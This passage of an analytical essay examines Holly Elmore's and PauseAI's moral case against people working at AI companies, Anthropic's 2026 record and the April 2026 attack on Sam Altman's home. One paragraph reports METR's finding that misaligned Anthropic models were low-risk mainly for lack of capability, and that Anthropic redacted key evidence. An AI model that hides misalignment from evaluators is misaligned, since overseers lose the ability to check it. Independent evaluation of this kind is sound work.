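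Carlsmith also addressed Elmore's worry about silence. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needs approval for writing about his work there but can publish freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He conceded that social pressure might still restrain him, and said that would be a strong reason to leave.

Elmore publicly called Carlsmith a "Sellout". Liron Shapira, a podcaster and member of PauseAI US, asked her about it in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). She said Carlsmith had listed every reason not to join Anthropic and then joined, and that she could not stand to see people congratulate him for it. Greg Colbourn had made a similar complaint in a comment under Carlsmith's essay, calling it "a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

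They are right that if taking the job is wrong, explaining at length why it might be wrong doesn't excuse it. But candour does matter to the charge of endorsing or excusing the company. Shapira suggested that a decent recruit would insist on saying publicly that somebody should stop Anthropic. Carlsmith had come close to this when he wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company now aiming at superintelligence, including Anthropic, to continue. Unlike Elmore, he thinks Anthropic should not shut down alone while others race on.

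The remaining charge is that the work helps the company. A likeable, dependable character makes Claude a better product and perhaps a safer one, and Habryka's warning about safety labels applies to such work. Carlsmith's pay is also a concern. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, a commenter asked why he was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic when his job might require him to conclude that releasing a model was unsafe. He had promised to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave, but acknowledged that some distorting incentive would remain.

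Elmore also said that Carlsmith joined because Anthropic was the most exciting place to be and that he "let himself be weak". She offered no evidence about his motives beyond the essay, and the accusation doesn't depend on any. She was softer on Shapira, who told her that he invests in AI stocks and gushes about Anthropic's coding tool. She called such investments morally corrupting, but when he asked whether their friendship was giving him immunity, she conceded that it might be.

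### Blaming the whole movement

In her June 2025 post, Elmore accused EA of having "a serious courage problem" and many of its members of caring more about their place in a tech elite than about what happens to the world. David Denkenberger asked whether she had seen any polls. She replied that the people who had let her down were influential ones in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington.

Denkenberger (2025) polled Forum users that August in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*. Of 39 voters, 13 percent thought nobody should ever build artificial general intelligence, 26 percent wanted some form of pause now, and another 21 percent wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was crossed. Most of the rest preferred other regulation. Just 5 percent wanted to speed AI up, and only at a safer American company.

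People have cited these numbers against Elmore, and they are evidence against any claim that ordinary effective altruists want a race. But a second question in the same survey is more relevant to complicity, and its results support her. Between 67 and 74 percent of 27 voters thought it acceptable to work for an AI company in some capacity, and about half of those accepted work on making models more capable. Neither result is reliable, because so few volunteers answered. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, posted on LessWrong with about 30 voters, similarly found support for a global pause now or soon alongside acceptance of safety jobs. Denkenberger conceded in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that forum users may not represent the movement's money or power.

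Elmore's posts became more sweeping. In a farewell to the Forum, she admitted she had been hypocritical in telling others they could not change AI companies from inside while she was trying to change EA from inside. She said she would no longer be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company, though they could contact her for help leaving. A reader who had given PauseAI $30,000 replied that writing off people like them was a mistake. In a fundraising appeal late in 2025, she said she had stopped considering herself an effective altruist, and readers again objected that she was describing other people.

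She answered them in *You can just leave EA*. She wrote that the movement's core controls its money and decides what counts as effective, so anyone who benefits from the name should accept responsibility for what the core does. She said she had herself been "co-signing the bad stuff" while she stayed. In a comment on the Forum, she also called the average effective altruist complicit in the safetywashing of OpenAI and Anthropic.

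This stretches complicity too far. Someone who recruits for Anthropic or publicly vouches for it helps the company, but someone who calls themselves an effective altruist because they give to malaria charities barely does. One reader said they used the name because they wanted to find the best way to help others and admired the people they had met in global development. Elmore could ask such a person to object to the movement's ties with AI companies. But to hold them responsible for those ties, she would need to show that their membership helps sustain the ties, and a shared label is weak evidence of that.

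### The slavery comparison

In *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, posted on 24 December, Elmore (2025) imagined the EA Forum in 1858. An abolitionist asks a forum user to oppose an uncle who owns slaves. The user answers that the uncle is family, that abolitionists are purists, and that running a plantation is the job the user trained for. Readers voted the post down to minus 23.

Jesse Gainsburg, who works on animal welfare and has compared factory farming to slavery, objected that slavery was a real and visible horror, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. Elmore replied that the people who want to work with the companies say they believe the risk is that serious. This is a fair answer to someone like Carlsmith. If putting people at risk is enough to wrong them, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe in double digits cannot dismiss the comparison to slavery just because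 nobody has died yet.

A plantation could not run without enslaving people, so anyone who managed one necessarily took part in a wrong. An AI company, by contrast, might build its systems without killing anyone, and a safety researcher may improve its chances of doing so. The dialogue assumes that the job on offer serves only the wrong, which Elmore and her critics disagree about. It works better as a satire of excuses, because family loyalty, career plans and hurt feelings are poor reasons for joining any harmful business, whether its harm is certain or likely.

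Commenters also disputed the history. Eric Neyman argued that an abolitionist was anyone who opposed slavery, and that most effective altruists would have done so, as most now oppose factory farming. Elmore had pointed out that many of them still eat meat, but Neyman thought giving up meat was a much higher standard, closer to refusing goods made by slaves. The Asterisk interview *Making Sense of Moral Change* gives some support to Elmore's distinction between opinion and action. Antislavery feeling was widespread by the 1780s, but people who saw that slavery was wrong also saw it as how the world worked.

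Ben West cited the New York Manumission Society as evidence that Elmore's imaginary forum user resembled a real opponent of slavery. The society promoted gradual emancipation, although more than half its members owned slaves. A committee proposed a timetable for members to free their own slaves, but the plan failed. Elmore replied that the plan was like the AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and that neither cause should depend on "the whims of the guilty parties". The example supports her more than West on this point, because the voluntary plan failed.

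### The funding allegation

Elmore alleges that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, refused to back her work on a pause in 2023 because it wanted Anthropic to succeed. She had earlier said only, in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, that the funder would not support her group "for political reasons", but by the end of 2025 she was saying that it had lied to her. She told Shapira that its staff had given her nonsensical objections to a pause while paying for brief studies of much stranger causes, and that in private they called Anthropic "our player". She did not say who had told her this.

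Open Philanthropy does not appear to have answered the allegation in public. It does have ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and he and Carlsmith both moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* states that he helped run the organisation through July 2023, so he may or may not still have been in charge when it turned Elmore down. When he left, he wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his work no longer involved much grantmaking.

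These facts show a conflict of interest, which is a good reason to want an explanation, but they don't establish why the funder said no. It might have doubted that a pause was achievable, disliked protest as a method or thought other applicants were better. Elmore's broader complaint, that AI safety in EA has become "a talent program for Anthropic", could be true without any secret motive, because a funder that sincerely believes in technical research will train people whose best job offers come from AI companies.

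### Anthropic's record in 2026

In April 2025 Elmore predicted that Anthropic would follow the same path as OpenAI. She thought that nothing, including Anthropic's own promises, would stop it from building bigger models, and that it wanted to appeal to national security officials.

Elmore was largely right about the promises. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Elmore told Shapira that Hubinger had helped write the company's first safety policy and had argued to her that such conditional commitments were the way to make AI safe. Hubinger is about as influential as a safety employee can be, and he was still at Anthropic after it dropped the commitments. This is better evidence for her view of employees' influence than anything she had in 2025.

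Elmore's judgement of Anthropic is also no longer unusual. The Next Web reports that a statement of 18 November, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to share Elmore's reasons, and people can criticise a company without condemning its staff.

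Her remark about national security has held up less well. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Elmore points out that the company's limits still let Claude help choose military targets. Even so, a company that cared only about pleasing the government would have given in.

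Anthropic has also given outside critics access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In its review of the company's risk report that October, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic therefore cooperated with outsiders who criticized it sharply, but the public could not check some of the most important evidence.

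OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations about a month after Anthropic did. Carlsmith had written that one way a company like Anthropic could help the world was by setting good industry practice. This may be an example, although OpenAI could have had its own reasons. He had also written that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would. About three months after he joined, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith* lists him as working on Claude's constitution.

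## Whether moral condemnation helps the cause

Elmore's accusations could set her cause back even if they are all fair. She argued for public campaigning in a 2023 essay on the EA Forum, before she fell out with most of her former allies. She distinguished the inside game, seeking change by working within institutions, from the outside game, putting public pressure on them. She argued that people in AI safety were playing only the inside game. In her view, that had made sense while most of the public dismissed AI risk as science fiction, but ChatGPT had made people more willing to listen.

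### The strategy of 2023

Her model was the animal movement. The Humane League is a charity that asks food companies to treat animals better and also holds protests. More radical groups, such as Direct Action Everywhere, may break into a factory farm at night, take some animals and film the rest. A company that fears a break-in has more reason to sign an agreement with the Humane League, which also looks reasonable compared with the radical groups.

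Elmore expected AI companies to respond in the same way. At the time, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested models, had to worry that companies would deny it access. She wrote that with enough public pressure, companies might be "begging ARC to evaluate their work". ARC's testing team later became METR, and Anthropic has since given it access close to what she predicted, though nobody has shown that public pressure was the reason.

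She also wanted a slogan that would do little harm if people misunderstood it. "Align AI" is hard to explain, and a politician who got it slightly wrong could end up backing a dangerous policy. "Regulate AI" can mean almost anything. "Pause AI" is short, and she thought most versions of a pause would be good.

Her biggest worry was partisanship. If Donald Trump said he wanted to "Pause AI", she wrote, his opponents would start to dislike the idea overnight. She thought the issue would become partisan whatever activists did, and that a broad coalition was the best protection. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United among the partners in an American protest on 20 October 2026, but not PauseAI. The coalition covers many concerns but leans well to the left, so conservatives could easily see a freeze as their opponents'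 cause.

Denkenberger later argued that society may get only one chance at a pause, and that a pause would be worth more once AI was greatly speeding up its own development. Elmore replied that nobody can time a political demand so precisely, and that a pause becomes more popular as people get used to the idea. The two have less to disagree about now that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

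The 2023 essay was more about pressure than blame. By April 2025, Elmore was arguing that "the way society sees AI development morally is what matters", because science would not solve the problem in time. Cotton-Barratt answered that the consensus she needed was "practically infeasible" without some big change. He could imagine scientists nearly agreeing and leading the way, or ordinary people becoming alarmed by AI's effects on their lives, but he thought the most likely change was better technology helping people reason and cooperate. Elmore pointed out that countries had signed nonproliferation treaties before. Cotton-Barratt thought a pause would be harder to agree on because AI has enormous commercial as well as military value.

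There are some signs of the public fright he described. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported on a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters during the October walkout. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future effects, but mainly because they worry about things such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. People with those worries might support a pause without accepting that building frontier AI is a grave wrong.

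### Whether condemnation closes conversations

In her interview with The Inside View, Elmore talked about using large protests to create stigma. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, made a harsher case in 2025, after the AI safety researcher Nate Soares urged people on LessWrong to speak more bravely about the danger. Miller wanted them to "label other people evil when they're doing evil things", including employees, investors and defenders of the industry. He proposed shaming and ostracising those in the industry, then welcoming back anyone who left and exposed their employer.

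His argument was partly about credibility. A parent who says somebody is threatening their children but won't denounce that person does not sound as if they mean it. In 2023, Elmore had similarly doubted how seriously AI safety people took their own warnings, because so few of them were protesting.

A commenter called TsviBT agreed that the conflict was moral but wanted to condemn the work instead of the worker. He was happy to tell someone "The work you're doing is evil", but the only people he called evil were a few industry leaders. He argued that calling ordinary researchers evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. PauseAI Global made much the same distinction in its September 2026 email about Elmore's organisation. Miller accepted that he was polarising people, but said that a decade of polite conversation had failed and that it was better to polarise while critics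 still had some leverage.

Even if politeness has failed, stigma may not work either. One of its intended targets, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said in the discussion that he doubted it would work and that PETA's similar tactics had done little for veganism. By then some commenters were debating whether Adolf Eichmann had really been evil, and he said the comparison to Eichmann made him unwilling to talk to them. Another commenter replied that if the danger was anywhere near as great as it seemed, it was hard not to conclude that people at the companies were committing history's greatest atrocity.

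The OpenAI researcher's reaction shows that harsh language can end a conversation with someone who was willing to have one. It is weaker evidence about students choosing a career, who may be easier to deter. In a 2023 essay, Elmore credited Mothers Against Drunk Driving with making drunk driving shameful, which is probably the best precedent for using stigma. But each drunk person who takes a taxi instead of driving makes the roads safer, whereas Elmore herself expects almost nothing to change at the AI companies if the effective altruists there quit. To slow AI development, stigma would have to deter a great many people or persuade legislators.

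### Whether campaigning erodes accuracy

Some people who share Elmore's fears dislike protest because it rewards overstatement. In October 2023, the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought her together with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had attended her protest against Meta with a sign that said "Careful Now", because he could think of nothing else that would fit and that he fully believed. He thought any given policy had at least a 20 percent chance of making things worse, so shouting for one felt almost dishonest.

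Elmore answered that a slogan can be vague and still be true. People who see "Pause AI" on a sign learn that AI is dangerous and that something can be done, and they don't need the details of a treaty. Miles worried that they might think Elmore wanted to stop useful, harmless AI as well. Elmore replied that she did mean to pause both development and deployment, though her written definition covers only the development of frontier models, a difference too detailed for the short slogan to show.

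Miles compared careful thinking to working in a clean room, where a little dirt can ruin the product, and politics to mud wrestling. He feared that someone who phrases a claim to persuade will forget why they phrased it that way and come to believe it. Elmore thought people could switch between the two, and said the fear of contamination reminded her of her own struggles with obsessive scruples. But she mentioned a fellow organiser who was unsure whether a pause was a good idea, though more confident that campaigning for one was. Someone in that position is asking the public to support a policy he doubts, and that kind of gap between public claims and private beliefs bothered Miles.

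By the end, Miles had moved somewhat closer to her view. He said people who prize rationality might be irrational in their reluctance to consider advocacy, though he was "not completely sold".

Four months later, Elmore's protest at OpenAI tested his worry. OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and *Time* then reported that it was taking on the Pentagon as a client. Elmore built the protest around that news, but her press release mistakenly said OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that states its mission. She corrected the word, told the protesters and spent hours tracking down copies of the mistake.

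In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Mikhail Samin (2024) accepted that the charter error was honest but objected to the corrected protest announcement. It did not mention that the work OpenAI had announced was on open-source cybersecurity tools, that OpenAI was also discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans, or that its policy still banned using its services to develop weapons. Samin wrote that three participants were surprised when he told them this. He had warned Elmore at the end of January that readers without the context might be misled.

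Elmore first defended the protest, saying that it was fair to oppose any work with the military and that her organisation did not answer to EA. She later conceded that she had known the subject too well to see how a newcomer would read the announcement, and said she was "chagrined at having miscommunicated". She denied any intent to mislead and blamed the rush of organising. In a note later added to one of his comments under the post, Samin said he now thought it more likely that the organisers had known the message was misleading.

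Jason, a commenter who analysed the flyer, found it significantly misleading but would not guess at anyone's motives. The public evidence supports little more than that. Samin's warning makes the omission harder to excuse, but Elmore says she found his criticisms confusing, so she may not have taken the warning in. Her account of the charter error also supports part of what Miles had feared. She says she had repeated the wrong word so often that she half convinced herself OpenAI had broken a more serious promise.

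Jason also pointed out that if readers decide both sides are slanting the facts, they will probably do nothing, which benefits the more powerful side. Mistakes like this one are especially harmful to a movement that accuses companies of breaking their word.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked Altman's house in San Francisco with an incendiary weapon. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

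The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reported that he used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. KRDO reported that elsewhere he had talked of "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health insurance executive.

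PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment. PauseAI said that none of the suspect's messages had explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one, and that he had never held a role in the organisation or attended its events. It banned him after the attack. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, as was usual with a ban, before colleagues realised investigators might need them.

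San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI but blamed nobody by name. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of the movement, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but raises the stakes, and that talk of doom can radicalise anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of groups like PauseAI. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can also feed resentment. PauseAI similarly argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint.

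Moderators urged restraint in this case, evidently without success. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. But people whom a peaceful group talks out of violence never make the news, so one failure is little evidence of how often PauseAI succeeds.

Softer language about blame might not have helped either. When police arrested him, he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Anyone can get that fear from the claim that AI might cause extinction, without any talk of blame, and AI companies' own staff make that claim. But the document also opposed AI company executives, and condemning people by name gives an angry reader particular people to be angry with. This is a good reason to condemn decisions and institutions instead.

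Critics can argue that so grave a charge is inconsistent with strictly lawful protest, because someone who thinks a company may kill their children ought to do more than hold a sign. Elmore told Miles that people should have a "deontological side constraint against violence", meaning a rule they keep even when breaking it seems likely to do good. Her reasons were that desperate people always find violence tempting and that it would backfire.

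PauseAI's own moral argument is a better reason to reject violence. PauseAI condemns AI developers for deciding, without anyone's authority, to put other people's lives at risk, and someone who firebombs a house does the same. This argument is also consistent with Elmore's approval of governments using force to enforce a treaty, because governments can have an authority that private attackers lack.

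None of this rules out a peaceful but illegal sit-in. Elmore's 2023 essay included civil disobedience by suffragists, and even John Brown's armed uprisings against slavery, among its examples of successful advocacy. If building frontier AI is as wrong as she says, trespassing in an office to stop it can hardly be worse. PauseAI's ban on breaking the law therefore needs a practical defence, and it has a reasonable one. Its members lobby legislators, and a clear rule is easier to enforce among frightened volunteers than a judgement about which crimes are harmless. PauseAI US makes volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. Five months before the attack on Altman's home, callers told police that Kirchner, whom Elmore had expelled, was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices.

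### Evidence on what persuades people

PauseAI's protests grew in 2026, but the growth doesn't show that moral condemnation works. Over the same months, AI became more capable, insiders gave public warnings, and other groups joined the marches, all of which could also have raised turnout. Attendance figures also leave out people the message put off.

Experiments can better isolate the effect of a message. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The catastrophe items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern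 about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In one experiment, people who read the catastrophe items rated the impact of present harms lower, but the effect narrowly missed significance after correction and did not appear in the next experiment.

This is useful to a movement that marches with people who care mainly about jobs or data centres, because it suggests that talk of extinction need not crowd out their concerns. But the experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding or what regulators pay attention to. They also tested only the risk claim, since none of the headlines accused developers of wronging anyone.

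Research on other subjects comes closer to the moral charge. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, tested arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms on 4,756 Americans in three studies. Both moral and nonmoral arguments persuaded people, but the moral ones also made them see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, which can make them less willing to compromise. *Moral Gridlock*, from the Association for Psychological Science, notes that such conviction can help a group fighting on moral grounds but can also stop legislators from acting.

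That trade-off matters more to PauseAI US than to a group that would accept only a treaty, because PauseAI US hopes to help pass milder measures. Supporters who have learned to see AI development as a grave wrong may reject those measures as a sell-out.

The audience also matters. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* found that moral appeals worked better than nonmoral ones on people whose view rested on morality, and worse on people whose view did not. *Framing Morality*, a review of such experiments, found that moral appeals sometimes backfired with people who knew little about the subject or were ideologically resistant. If the same holds for AI, condemnation may work better on effective altruists, many of whom chose their careers on moral grounds, than on passers-by. *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations* provides some contrary evidence, suggesting that presenting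 harms as wrongs can give people a sense of obligation, but its participants leaned liberal.

None of these studies tested PauseAI's message, and no published experiment seems to have compared calling AI dangerous with calling its builders wrongdoers.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) is a more direct test of Elmore's claim that radicals help moderates. It reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. Participants read about a group with moderate or radical aims and moderate or radical tactics, then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. Support for the moderate group was slightly higher when the first group used radical tactics, such as blocking traffic or advocating violence. In the climate experiment, it was 73 rather than 69 on the scale used.

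Radical aims, by contrast, left support for the moderate group almost unchanged in the animal rights experiment, while average support for the group that held them fell from 4.46 to 2.53. This is a problem for Elmore, because PauseAI's aims are more radical than those of most AI safety groups but its tactics are lawful and mild. The experiments do not refute her, however, because they measured how much people liked each group, not which policies they thought reasonable or what companies would concede under pressure. Early polls also found that many Americans supported a pause, so a demand that seems extreme to people in AI safety may not seem extreme to the public.

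On this evidence, PauseAI may gain more from the presence of a more radical group, Stop AI, than other safety groups gain from the presence of PauseAI. But Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents can cancel the benefit by associating moderates with radicals. After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist".
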